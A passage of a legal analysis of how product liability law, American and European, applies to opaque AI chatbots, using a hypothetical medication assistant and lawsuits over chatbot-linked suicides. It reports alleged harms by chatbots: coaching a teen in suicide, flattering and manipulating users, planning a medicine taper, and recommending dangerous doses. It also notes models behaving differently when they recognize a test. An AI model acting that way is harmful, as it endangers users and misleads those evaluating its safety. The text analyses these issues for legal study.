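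On August 3, 2026, the supreme court reversed that decision, with one justice dissenting. In *Gilead Tenofovir Cases*, Justice Groban (2026) wrote for the majority that drug companies owe no duty of care to users of an existing, nondefective drug when deciding whether and when to develop a possibly safer one. The majority strongly doubted that a manufacturer could ever be negligent toward someone hurt by a nondefective product, but left that question open.

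The decision depends heavily on what a company can know before large trials. According to figures Groban cites, about a third of drugs in phase II trials, which usually involve up to several hundred patients, advance to phase III, and 25 to 30 percent of those do well enough to go forward. A company with results from 20 patients therefore cannot be sure that its new drug is safer. Even if the drug succeeds in trials, the FDA might reject it, or a doctor might reasonably prefer the old one. The majority also worried that a duty to develop safer versions would draw money away from diseases that have no treatment.

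Stempel (2026), in *California Supreme Court Rules for Gilead*, describes the ruling as rejecting a "duty to innovate". Gibson Dunn's *California Supreme Court Rejects a “Duty to Innovate” for Drug Manufacturers* (2026) notes that the court's reasoning relies on TAF's early stage of development. A company that had finished the large trials and then held the drug back would have a weaker claim to the same protection.

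Suppose the medication company had a second model that gave fewer dangerous answers in early tests, but kept selling the first. It could cite *Gilead* to argue that promising early results are not knowledge. Unlike Gilead's patients, who conceded that TDF was sound, the injured patient would argue that the first model was defective and offer the second as evidence that the company could have done better. Replacing the model would also involve far fewer uncertain steps, because no agency has to approve a new chatbot and no doctor has to prescribe it. The company might be able to run large tests in days and switch models the same week, whereas TAF needed about five more years of trials and review after Gilead resumed work.

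### How AI models compare with drugs

Developers can fairly cite the drug cases to show that a product is not defective, or its sale negligent, merely because its mechanism is unknown. A plaintiff who relied only on Dario Amodei's admission that nobody understands how AI models work would be in much the same position as a patient who relied only on the lithium label's statement that the drug's mechanism is unknown.

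Drugs are a less helpful comparison when it comes to testing. A drug company measures harm to actual patients against a control group before it sells the drug. An AI developer more often grades its model's answers to test questions, which is only indirect evidence of how many users will be hurt. Evaluation awareness can weaken that evidence further, because a model that recognizes a test may behave differently than it would with users. Researchers don't face this problem when they measure a drug's effect on the liver.

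But drug trials are slow, expensive and risky for the people in them, so they are fairly small. With 3,000 people taking the drug, researchers have about a 95 percent chance of seeing a side effect that affects one person in 1,000, but only about a 26 percent chance if it affects one in 10,000. The medication company can ask its assistant three million questions without endangering anyone. It therefore has less excuse than a drug company for missing a fairly rare fault, as long as it asks the right questions and can reliably check the answers.

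A general-purpose model does not need federal approval before its release. The FDA does review some medical software and might well treat the medication assistant as a medical device. If it did, the company could offer the FDA's review as evidence that outside experts had weighed the risks and benefits. Without such a review, the jury would mainly have the company's own judgment that the assistant was good enough to sell.

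Drug labels also list the conditions that a drug is approved to treat, and trials measure its benefits and risks for those conditions, though doctors can legally prescribe it for other purposes. A general chatbot has hardly any such limits. The same model may help with a tax return and a missed dose of medicine, and test results for one use may be weak evidence of how it performs in the other. The medication assistant is closer to a drug in this respect, since the company can say what it is for and test it for that use.

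The biggest difference is probably that there is no expert between the company and the user. A doctor who prescribes lithium orders the blood tests and can stop the treatment, but the user of a medication chatbot may simply follow its advice. Courts have set aside the learned intermediary rule when no doctor made a decision about the individual patient. In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1968), a man was paralyzed after taking a polio vaccine at a mass immunization clinic. The risk for adults was only about one in a million, but a federal appeals court held that Wyeth had a duty to ensure that a warning reached the people taking the vaccine. A developer that sells its model only to hospital pharmacists, who check each answer, has a much stronger case for being treated like a drug company.

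A drug stays the same after its trials. A Keppra tablet sold this year contains the same active ingredient as the tablets tested in trials, and its manufacturer generally needs FDA approval to make a major change to the formula. Chatbot companies often replace the model, retrain it or rewrite its system prompt, and any of these changes can alter the chatbot's answers about doses. A company could test its medication assistant thoroughly in March and have little evidence about the version a patient used in June.

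## The development risk defense in Europe

European Union law gives a company a defense if it proves that nobody could have known of a danger. The rules come from two directives, which are EU laws that each member state must write into its own law. Article 7(e) of the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (1985) exempts a producer from liability if it proves that the science and technology of the time did not "enable the existence of the defect to be discovered".

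The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the old rules for products that companies place on the market after 8 December 2026. (A May 2026 correction changed the date from 9 December, which had left products released that day under neither directive.) Article 11(1)(e) keeps the defense in slightly different words. The company must prove that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defectiveness, either at release or while the product was within the manufacturer's control.

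Both directives impose strict liability, so the injured person must prove the damage, the defect and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the producer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, a test closer to the American consumer expectations test than to the *Restatement (Third)*. A European company that wants to argue it could not have known of a danger therefore depends heavily on the development risk defense.

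### Whose knowledge counts

The United Kingdom, then a member state, worded the defense differently in its Consumer Protection Act 1987. A company could escape liability if a producer of similar products could not have been expected to discover the defect. The European Commission sued, arguing that this turned strict liability into negligence. The European Court of Justice dismissed the suit in *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), partly because no British court had yet misread the Act and the Act required courts to follow the directive.

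The judges nevertheless set a demanding standard by holding that the defense depends on the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, not on the industry's usual practice or the company's own knowledge. The only limit they recognized was that the knowledge must have been accessible at the time.

Giuseppe Tesauro, the advocate general who advised the court, thought that one isolated opinion could make a risk foreseeable, even if every other scientist disagreed. To illustrate accessibility, he compared an American study in an international English-language journal with one that an academic in Manchuria had published in Chinese in a local journal. He thought it would be unreasonable to expect a European manufacturer to know about the Manchurian study.

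The European rule is stricter than the one in *Anderson*, the California asbestos case, which judges a company by generally recognized knowledge. Suppose one university team posts a paper showing that the medication assistant's underlying model mishandles missed doses, and most experts ignore it. The company could argue in California that the danger was not generally recognized, but it would probably lose the defense in Europe, because AI researchers usually publish online in English, where any developer can find their work.

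Unpublished research is harder to classify. In *A and Others v The National Blood Authority and Others* (2001), Mr Justice Burton of the High Court suggested that the modern equivalent of the Manchurian study might be a document kept in one company's laboratory. If a rival developer had found the dosing fault and kept quiet, the medication company might still have the defense. The rival would struggle to use the defense itself because it had already found the fault.

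Because the test is objective, a developer's admissions matter less in Europe than in an American negligence case, where the plaintiff often needs to prove what the company knew. A European court would presume that even a developer that had admitted nothing knew about any danger described in accessible research. Every developer can read Dario Amodei's essay on the unknown workings of AI models, so it is about as relevant to his competitors as to Anthropic. But it is weak evidence that anyone could have discovered a particular defect.

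### Known dangers that nobody can find in time

Courts have disagreed about whether the defense covers companies that know a few of their products are dangerous but cannot tell which ones.

Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, ruled on the defense in 1995, after a reusable bottle of mineral water exploded and injured a child. The company could not have found the crack in the bottle even with all reasonable precautions. According to *Haftung für fehlerhafte Produkte* (1996), a notice from the HVBG, a federation of German accident insurers, the court held that the defense covers only development risks, so a company can use it for a design defect but not for a manufacturing defect. Burton, who read the decision in translation, thought its main point was broader, that a defect does not become a development risk merely because nobody can avoid it. The danger of refillable bottles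 of fizzy drinks had long been known.

The Bundesgerichtshof's *Zur Haftung eines Fahrzeugherstellers für die Fehlauslösung von Airbags* (2009) concerned the design of an airbag system. In April 2003, two side airbags in a BMW went off without a crash. The driver said that he had hit a pothole or swerved onto the unpaved shoulder, and that the airbags injured an artery in his neck and caused a stroke. The lower court found that blows to the underside of the car had produced vibrations very similar to those of a crash, so the system had worked as BMW designed it.

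BMW had recalled earlier models in Mexico and the United States in 1999 because their side airbags had misfired. It installed new software in those cars and changed the software again before building the car in this case. The lower court thought these changes entitled BMW to trust that the danger was gone, but the Bundesgerichtshof disagreed. It asked whether anyone could have recognized the general risk of the design, not whether BMW could have found the fault in this particular car. It sent the case back for more fact-finding without finding BMW liable. An AI developer would be in a similar position if it found dangerous dosing advice in one model, retrained it and assumed that the next version was safe.

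The German judges applied a different standard to what BMW should have done about the danger. A manufacturer has to adopt a safer design only when that design is ready for mass production, not while engineers are still testing it. An experimental interpretability tool could therefore defeat a developer's defense by revealing a fault, even if the tool were too immature for the law to require its use as a safeguard. If no safer design exists, the court must weigh the risks against the benefits and decide whether the company should have sold the product at all. A developer would raise this issue by arguing that nobody knows how to make its model safer.

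Burton gave the fullest analysis in the blood case. The 114 claimants had caught hepatitis C from transfusions or blood products since March 1988. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the infection but did not tell patients unless they asked, and Britain did not begin routine screening until September 1991. The blood authority argued that it could not have known which bags were infected. Burton held that this made no difference, because a producer that supplies a product with a known risk does so "at his own risk". He reasoned that a defense meant for unknown dangers should not protect companies from known ones. The authority lost even though it was obliged to supply blood. An AI developer has no obligation to release a model, so it would find it harder to win sympathy.

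Two courts had ruled the other way shortly before. In a Dutch case usually cited as *Scholten v Foundation Sanquin of Blood Supply* (1999), a patient caught HIV from the blood of a donor infected too recently for screening tests to detect the virus. The Amsterdam court found the blood defective but accepted the defense, because a newer test was not yet practical for screening donations. Australian law contains a similar defense. In *Graham Barclay Oysters v Ryan* (2000), people caught hepatitis A from oysters, and the seller won on this defense because it had no way of discovering the virus in the particular oysters it sold, even though the general risk was known.

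Burton found neither case persuasive. The Australian statute refers to "that defect" in the goods that caused the loss, so it points more clearly than the directive does to the defect in the individual oyster. He also doubted that the lawyers in either case had argued that general knowledge of the danger was enough to defeat the defense.

The blood authority's best argument came from the text of the directive. Article 7(b) protects a producer whose product was probably sound when it left the factory, so "defect" there must mean a defect in the individual product. The authority argued that the word should mean the same in Article 7(e). Jane Stapleton, a leading scholar of product liability, had also written in 1993 that the defense seemed to cover well-known risks such as hepatitis in blood. Most of the other scholars Burton cited favored the patients, and his reading fits better with a law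 designed to compensate people without proof of fault. But the European Court of Justice has not settled the question, so a court in another country could still follow the Amsterdam decision.

### What this means for an AI model

An AI developer has only one model to check and can test it without using it up, whereas an oyster seller has to check each oyster separately. But customers ask endlessly varied questions, so the closest equivalent to an infected bag of blood is a dangerous answer that the developer could not find in advance.

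Suppose the medication company has written that its assistant sometimes recommends dangerous doses and that the company cannot catch every such answer. Under Burton's approach, the company would almost certainly lose the defense, even if no available test could have found the answer that hurt the patient. The German decisions suggest the same result. Under the Amsterdam approach, the company could use its admission to support the defense, because it would already have said that no practical test could find these answers.

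A developer has a better argument if it has admitted only that its model may misbehave in ways nobody has thought of, because, unlike the blood authority, it would not know which danger to look for. Drug companies likewise know that any new medicine could have an unexpected side effect. If such general knowledge defeated the defense, hardly any innovative company could use it, and Burton accepted that the defense should protect companies from truly unknown dangers.

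As with foreseeability, the result depends on how broadly the court describes the risk. Under the approach in the airbag case, a court would probably ask whether anyone could have recognized the general risk of bad dosing advice, not the risk that the assistant would double the dose of one drug when a patient mixed two languages. The defense is more plausible when the kind of harm is new. For instance, the first developer whose chatbot reinforced a user's delusions might have been able to prove that no accessible research described such a danger. Its competitors could not have proved this after doctors had published a few cases.

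Tesauro thought that producers could protect themselves against foreseeable risks by doing more research or buying insurance. Insurance is reasonable for a company whose chatbot occasionally gives a wrong dose, but less helpful for the largest dangers, since Anthropic has told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident.

The medication company could also use its admission earlier in the case, to argue that the assistant is not defective. Burton accepted that people are entitled to expect less safety from a product whose risks they know and accept. He found that the blood patients had not known of the risk, but most chatbot users have seen a notice that the answers may be wrong. The company would still have trouble persuading a court that the public accepts dangerous dosing advice from a product sold to advise on medicines.

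The European Parliament and Council's new *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes this argument harder. Its recitals are explanatory notes that help courts interpret the binding articles, and according to one, a company cannot avoid liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects of a product". A general statement that a model may do unexpected things would help a company even less than such a list.

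### Software, learning and updates

Lawyers long disagreed about whether software was a product under the 1985 directive. The new directive expressly covers software, whether customers install it or use it over the internet, and the recitals name AI systems and their providers. OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service would therefore be much weaker in the EU than in the United States. The directive also covers medically recognized psychological harm, which matters for claims like those in the San Francisco suits. It does not cover free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a business, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects.

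According to the recitals, information is not a product, so the rules do not cover the content of an e-book. The European Court of Justice had already applied this principle in 2021, in a case against an Austrian newspaper. The newspaper's health column had mistakenly recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours rather than minutes, and a reader suffered a toxic reaction. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

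The medication company would cite this case and argue that its assistant only supplies information. The patient would reply that the newspaper printed a fixed text by a human author, whereas the company's software generates a new answer for each user. The patient seems to have the better argument, since lawmakers chose to cover AI systems and much of what those systems produce is text, but the courts will have to decide.

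Under Article 4, a product stays within the manufacturer's control as long as the manufacturer can supply updates, which a chatbot company can nearly always do. This makes the development risk defense harder to use. Suppose the medication company releases its assistant in January 2027, researchers publish a reliable way to detect dangerous dosing advice that December, and the assistant injures a patient in February 2028. Under American law, it is uncertain whether the company can rely on what was known at release. In the EU, the company would probably have to prove that the fault was still undiscoverable after the researchers published their method. It could argue that either the time of release or the period of control is enough, because Article 11 joins them with "or". However, the recital on the defense mentions only the period of control, which favors the patient.

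A company can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after release. The new directive removes this defense if the defect comes from software within the company's control, including an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. The directive does not require companies to issue updates, and a better version does not in itself prove that the earlier one was defective. But a developer that knew its model gave dangerous advice and left it unchanged could not defend itself by arguing that the defect arose after release.

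Courts must also consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. If learning changes an AI system substantially, it counts as newly released on the date of the change, and an injured person normally has ten years from that date to sue. A substantial change made after 8 December 2026 could also bring an older chatbot under the new directive.

In the recital on learning, the European Parliament and Council write that a manufacturer should still be liable for the resulting harm if it designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour". That sentence would help a plaintiff who can also cite a developer's admission that its model is unpredictable. The developer could reply that the sentence follows a passage about products that learn after release, while the weights of most chatbots stay fixed between updates. It could also reply that the sentence concerns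 whether a product is defective, and that lawmakers kept the development risk defense without an exception for AI. A court could apply both the recital and the defense by finding the product defective and then letting the developer try to prove that the danger was undiscoverable.

### How an admission can help with proof

In many European countries, injured people have not had the broad right to a company's internal documents that American plaintiffs have. Article 9 of the new directive gives them a more limited right. If an injured person presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence it has. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the company to present technical material in an understandable form and to compile new documents from its existing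 records.

The patient in the medication case could ask for the company's dose tests, other users' complaints and the record of her conversation. She could not get an explanation of the model's answer, because the company does not have one. The model's weights would be of little use to her.

Article 10 leaves the burden of proof on the injured person but lets the court presume some facts, which the company can then rebut. The court presumes that the product was defective in any of three situations:

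- The company failed to disclose evidence that the court had ordered it to disclose.
- The product broke a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.
- The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes.

If the product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the harm. A patient with a record of the assistant telling her to take a dangerous dose could argue that this was an obvious malfunction, and she would not need to mention the model's opacity.

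Opacity matters more when the fault is less obvious. Suppose a man talks with the assistant for months, stops taking his heart medicine, and then has a heart attack. He blames the model's tendency to agree with its users. The company replies that he had disliked the medicine for years and would have stopped taking it anyway.

A claimant could rely on Article 10(4), under which the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if two conditions are met. First, proving them must be excessively difficult despite the company's disclosures, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity. The European Parliament and Council list machine learning as a source of complexity, along with any causal link that would require the claimant to explain "the inner workings of an AI system". The claimant has to give arguments for the difficulty but does not have to prove it. Second, the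 claimant must show that the product was likely defective, or that a causal link is likely, depending on which is too difficult to prove.

The chief executive's statement that nobody understands how such models reach their answers would be strong evidence of this difficulty. If the developer cannot explain the model, the claimant can hardly be expected to, even with a lawyer's help. The company may dispute the difficulty, but it would then have to explain why its chief executive told the public otherwise. Courts in continental Europe generally have no hearsay rule that would exclude the statement.

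The statement would not help him show that the defect or the causal link was likely. He would need evidence about the model's behavior, such as complaints from other users or the company's own tests. His expert could also run 500 simulated conversations with patients unsure about their medicine. If the assistant encouraged 60 of them to stop taking it, and a competing model encouraged only 5, the court would have good evidence of a defect. The court would still have to decide whether the assistant had probably influenced this man, and his messages from the weeks before he stopped might matter more than the experiment.

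National courts will have to decide how strong the evidence must be for something to be "likely". The presumption could make a large difference in Germany, where a judge ordinarily has to be convinced that a fact is true. It may add less in Ireland, where a claimant already wins by showing that her account is more likely true than not.

Opacity also makes the presumption harder to rebut. A company that understood its model might be able to show that the feature the man blames played no part in the conversation, but without that understanding it has to rely on tests of the model's behavior. Such tests can be good enough, as drug trials show, but only if the company ran tests that resemble the man's situation.

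If the company then turns to the development risk defense, it must argue that even the most advanced science could not have revealed the defect. The more convincingly it argues this, the more reasonable it seems that the man could not prove the defect himself. His position is consistent, because the best researchers may be able to discover a defect that is too difficult for one patient to prove.

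### Differences between countries

The development risk defense was a political compromise. The European Commission first proposed making producers liable even for defects that nobody could have discovered. The final 1985 directive included the defense but allowed each member state to exclude it. Luxembourg and Finland had done so by 2001, as the High Court of Justice noted in the blood case. Spain excludes it for food and medicines, and France for products derived from the human body, such as blood. Most other member states, including Germany, have kept it for ordinary products. Germany has a separate strict liability law for medicines.

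Under Article 18 of the new directive, states can keep their existing exclusions if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. A new exclusion must be limited to specific categories of products, serve the public interest and be proportionate. A state might be able to justify one for medical chatbots on public health grounds, but it would be harder to argue that all AI systems are a specific category.

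Member states must have their new national laws in force by the same date. The German government approved its bill in December 2025, which left parliament about a year to pass it. If a country is late, an injured person there generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company and would have to sue under the existing national law. Judges must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as the national law's wording allows.

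The United Kingdom has left the EU and does not have to adopt the new rules, so its 1987 Act still applies. Burton's view of the development risk defense remains influential there, but other judges have rejected part of his reasoning on defects. He had refused to consider whether the producer could have avoided the danger, but in *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), a case about an artificial hip, another High Court judge held that this can be relevant.

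The Law Commission, which advises the government on reforming the law of England and Wales, began a review of product liability in 2025, partly because the Act predates modern software and AI. Unless the law changes, a British patient would first have to persuade a court that the medication assistant is a product, and she could not rely on the Article 10 presumptions.

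## Whether an opaque design is a defective design

American courts have two main tests for a design defect. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if its avoidable dangers outweigh the cost of avoiding them. Neither test depends on whether the company knew of the defect or understands how its product works, so a developer's admission that its model is opaque matters only if it helps prove something else, such as how dangerous the product is or whether a safer one was possible.

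### *Barker* and *Soule*

In California, plaintiffs can use either test under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). Ray Barker was filling in for the regular operator of a high-lift loader when it seemed about to tip over. He scrambled out, and falling lumber hit him. He argued that the loader should have had a roll bar, seat belts and outriggers (extendable legs that steady a machine).

The state's supreme court told jurors applying the risk-utility test to weigh how serious and how likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what drawbacks it would have had. The court made the manufacturer prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks, because manufacturers usually know much more than their customers about feasibility and cost.

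That reasoning still applies to an opaque model. The medication company can't explain why its assistant told a patient to double her dose, but it can know its test results, what a filter would cost and which safeguards it rejected. If it never collected this information, it will struggle to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

The court also wanted jurors to focus on the product rather than the manufacturer's conduct. The chief executive's statement that nobody understands these models does not make the assistant more or less dangerous, so it is less useful here than in a negligence claim, where the patient can offer it as evidence of notice.

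In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the court limited the consumer expectations test to cases in which ordinary experience tells jurors how safely the product should have performed. Terri Soule's Camaro collided with another car, and the left front wheel broke free and smashed the floor into her ankles. Drivers know that a car shouldn't explode at a stoplight, but they don't know how a wheel assembly should hold up in a particular collision. The court therefore held that jurors in a case like Soule's should weigh the design's risks and benefits, with help from experts.

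A complicated product can still fail in a simple way, which matters because a developer would argue that a language model is far more complicated than a Camaro. In *McCabe v. American Honda* (2002), a California appeals court let a driver use the consumer expectations test after her airbag failed to inflate in what she said was a frontal crash, even though few drivers know how airbag sensors work. Another appeals court had rejected the test in *Pruitt v. General Motors* (1999), where the airbag inflated in a minor collision.

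The medication patient would rely on *McCabe*. She doesn't need to know anything about model weights to expect that a medication assistant won't recommend a dangerous dose. The test would fit her case less well if she complained that the assistant had failed to detect subtle signs of confusion in her messages, because ordinary users don't know how well software can do that.

### Whether candor lowers expectations

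The company might argue that people should expect mistakes from a product whose own maker says nobody understands it. But the test depends on what ordinary users expect, and few patients read essays by chief executives. They are much more likely to have seen the company's advertisements, which probably describe the assistant as helpful and reliable.

As it would be in Europe, the statement is also too general to make patients expect dangerous doses. If a general admission were enough, a company could make its product legally less defective without making it safer. For example, a carmaker could defend brakes that sometimes fail by announcing that its engineers didn't understand them.

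Still, expectations change as people learn about a product. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, good whiskey is not defective merely because it makes people drunk, since everyone knows that it does. If people became equally familiar with a particular kind of chatbot error, the consumer expectations test would offer less protection against it. Years of news reports and personal experience would probably do more to create that familiarity than one executive's admission.

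### When the plaintiff must show a safer design

Many states follow the *Restatement (Third)* and require the plaintiff to show a reasonable alternative design. A Texas statute, for example, requires proof of a safer design that was feasible when the product left the company's control and would not have substantially impaired the product's usefulness. Florida's supreme court rejected the *Restatement*'s approach in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015), an asbestos case, and kept the consumer expectations test.

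Under the *Restatement*, the plaintiff doesn't have to build the alternative design; a qualified expert can testify that it was practical. This matters in AI cases because few injured people could afford to train a large language model to prove their point.

According to National Law Review, developers' comments about opacity suggest that AI products may not fit the usual arguments about feasible alternatives, because nobody can link a particular answer to particular programming. This makes it hard for a plaintiff to show that the developer should have set the weights differently, but many alternative designs don't change the weights. A worker who says that a saw needed a blade guard doesn't have to explain why the blade slipped. The medication patient can likewise argue that the assistant needed a dose check without explaining how the model arrived at the dose.

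Opacity can even strengthen the plaintiff's case. A company that didn't understand a fault well enough to remove it from the model had more reason to install a safeguard around the model. If the chief executive admitted that nobody could fix such faults within the model, the company would find it harder to justify leaving out a cheap external safeguard.

### The argument that opacity is a choice

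Some legal scholars argue that developers chose opacity and should answer for it. Abungu builds on *Deconstructing Design Decisions*, a 2024 article by Andrew Selbst, Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Elizabeth Kumar about how engineers decide what to leave out of a problem. In their example, an engineer designing a coffee machine treats water and beans as inputs and coffee as the output, and ignores where the water and beans come from. Selbst and his coauthors argue that such decisions contain hidden claims about who is responsible for what, and that courts should examine them.

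Abungu applies this to language models. Developers define their problem as getting the most accurate output from a given input, and let training find whatever internal rules achieve it. They could use more transparent methods, such as decision trees (chains of yes-or-no questions), systems of written rules or small neural networks. They usually don't, because the results would be less accurate or harder to scale.

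He considers three objections:

- Opacity may be inherent in such complex systems rather than a result of engineers' choices. Abungu finds this persuasive but incomplete, because developers still chose to build systems of that kind and could have paid more attention to the known risks.
- AI companies spend heavily on interpretability, so they can hardly have ignored it. Abungu replies that this research is mostly an attempt to deal with the consequences of choices that put performance first.
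- The whole industry uses these methods. He answers that courts can find an industry's custom careless, as they did in the tugboat case.

Abungu makes this argument about negligence and leaves others to apply it to product liability. In a design defect case it would be only a starting point, because every design involves choices. A convertible's soft roof, for example, is a choice that makes the car more dangerous in a rollover. The plaintiff still has to show that another choice would have been better overall, except in California, where the company has to show that it would not have been.

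Developers can reply that nobody knows how to build an interpretable model that does the same job. A decision tree, for example, is easy to interpret but can't hold a conversation about a patient's medicines. Researchers are working on language models that are easier to understand, but so far these need far more computing power. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained small models with most of their weights fixed at zero, which made it much easier to trace how the models did simple tasks. These models needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of similar ability.

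A developer could also argue that a decision tree is a different product rather than a safer version of the same one. In *Dreisonstok v. Volkswagenwerk* (1974), a passenger who was badly hurt when a Volkswagen van hit a telephone pole argued that the van had much less protective space in front of her than an ordinary car. The federal appeals court refused to judge the van by the standard of a sedan, because putting the seats at the very front gave the van so much room at a low price.

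The reply is weaker for narrow tasks. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that transparent models often perform as well as opaque ones when the data consist of a limited number of meaningful facts. One of her examples was a short list of rules based on age, sex and criminal record, which predicted new arrests about as accurately as a secret commercial system used by American courts. Looking up the maximum dose of a drug is even simpler. The medication company may need an opaque model to understand the patient's question, but not to look up the dose.

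### Comparing the alternatives with numbers

The patient could argue that the company could have used an interpretable model in the medication assistant, added safeguards to the opaque one, or released the product later or to fewer people.

Suppose the assistant as sold causes 40 injuries a year, at an average cost of $1 million each. A dose-limit check, which blocks any answer recommending a dose above a listed safe maximum, would cost $6 million a year and prevent 30 of those injuries. An interpretable model would prevent 35, because engineers could find and remove most of the faults that cause overdoses. But it would give worse advice in general, for instance by missing dangerous drug combinations, and so would cause 100 new injuries.

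| Design | Injuries a year | Cost of injuries | Cost of the change | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant as sold | 40 | $40 million | None | $40 million |
| With a dose-limit check | 10 | $10 million | $6 million | $16 million |
| With an interpretable model | 105 | $105 million | Ignored here | At least $105 million |

The check reduces the total cost by $24 million a year, so a jury could easily find a design without it defective. The company wouldn't answer the patient's argument by pointing out that the assistant helps millions of people, because it would help nearly all of them with the check installed too. The company would do better to argue that the check itself causes harm, since some patients need unusually high doses and a blocked answer might delay their treatment. With these numbers, the check would still be worth installing if it caused fewer than 24 such injuries.

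The interpretable model would cause a net loss of at least $65 million a year, even if it cost nothing to build. It would probably have saved a patient who was injured by a double dose, since it prevents 35 of 40 such injuries, but she would still lose if she relied on it as her alternative design. Under the *Restatement*, it is not enough that another design would have prevented the plaintiff's injury if that design would have introduced equal or greater dangers, including dangers to other people.

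The result could change as research improves. If a later interpretable model caused only 5 new injuries and cost $10 million a year, it would save $20 million compared with the assistant as sold. A plaintiff could then use it as an alternative design, though the dose check would still be slightly better value.

The patient must also show that the missing dose check would have prevented her own injury, because it would not have prevented 10 of the 40 injuries. If the company has kept her conversation, an expert can settle this fairly easily by comparing the recommended dose with the table, without anyone having to explain the model's weights.

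It is harder to say whether a narrower release counts as an alternative design. A rule that makes the assistant refuse questions about changing a dose is part of the product's design, and so is a version that sends every answer to a pharmacist first. Jurors could weigh the injuries such limits would prevent against the help that patients would lose. Selling nothing is usually not an alternative design, because under the *Restatement* the plaintiff generally has to propose a safer version of the product. The *Restatement* makes an exception for products so dangerous and of so little use that no reasonable person would sell them, and gives the exploding cigar as an example.

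Delaying a release doesn't change the product unless the company uses the time to improve it. A complaint about early release therefore fits negligence better, because the jury there considers the company's decisions directly. The patient would argue that three more months of testing would have revealed the problem and led the company to add the check.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The ruling in *Garcia* is the most detailed so far on chatbot design. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, spent months talking to characters on the company's app before he killed himself in February 2024. Some of her complaints were about what the characters said, but others were about the app's features, including its failure to confirm users' ages or let them exclude indecent content.

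In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the plaintiff's claims proceed. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, she reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects" in the app. She therefore treated the app as a product for claims about those defects, but not for claims about ideas.

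The distinction between a defect and an idea could weaken the medication patient's case. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after they relied on a mushroom encyclopedia and ate poisonous mushrooms they had picked. A federal appeals court held that the information in the book was not a product. If the patient complains only that the assistant's advice was wrong, the company will cite this case. Her claim would be stronger if she complained that the software had no dose check. The court also suggested that software might count as a product if it fails to do what its makers designed it to do.

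Conway allowed the company to assert its users' First Amendment right to receive speech, but she was not prepared to hold at that early stage that the chatbots' output was speech. In July 2025, she refused to let the company appeal immediately, according to National Law Review. The settlement ended the case before trial, so no jury decided whether the app was defective and no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

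The ruling did not depend on opacity. Programmers can add the features that mattered most to Conway's reasoning, such as age checks and content filters, without understanding why a character says a particular thing.

### The coordinated ChatGPT cases

The largest group of chatbot design claims is now in San Francisco, under the name ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, JCCP 5431. A judge there agreed in February 2026 to coordinate twelve suits from around California (San Francisco Superior Court, *Order re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). By December 1 there were 33 suits, all before Judge Ethan Schulman (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026).

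The best-known suit concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who killed himself in April 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT became his confidant and coached him in suicide. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that they rely partly on the consumer expectations test, arguing that the chatbot was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect.

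The family also proposes a safer design. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, the complaint alleges that OpenAI could already identify and stop dangerous conversations, direct users to help and flag messages for human review. The family says that the company used this technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. If the family can prove this, OpenAI will find it hard to dispute that the alternative design was feasible, because it had already built the safeguard.

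Other plaintiffs describe the design more broadly. In a memorandum supporting the petition that the San Francisco Superior Court later granted, lawyers for seven of them listed these alleged defects:

- a memory that stored intimate details about users from one conversation to the next
- human-like mannerisms that conveyed empathy
- sycophancy, meaning a tendency to flatter users and affirm their emotions
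- a tendency to keep conversations going
- constant availability, which could allow the chatbot to replace human relationships

These seven suits also allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative" (Fortune, 2025). A later release would have helped the plaintiffs only if OpenAI had used the time to make the model less sycophantic or add safeguards.

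Tech Justice Law and other firms filed three more suits in October 2026. In one, the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, alleges that ChatGPT drew him into philosophical conversations that convinced him death was freedom. The family also alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services when he asked whether he should kill himself. The other two plaintiffs say that months of manipulation by the chatbot made them psychotic (Tech Justice Law, 2026).

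The suit closest to the medication example alleges that ChatGPT designed a schedule for a woman with epilepsy to taper off her anti-seizure medicine. She later died, and her parents sued in California, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. A check on maximum doses would not have helped her, because the alleged danger was taking too little. Her parents would need a different alternative design, such as one with a rule against planning how a patient will stop taking an anti-seizure drug without a doctor.

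### OpenAI's defenses and the role of opacity

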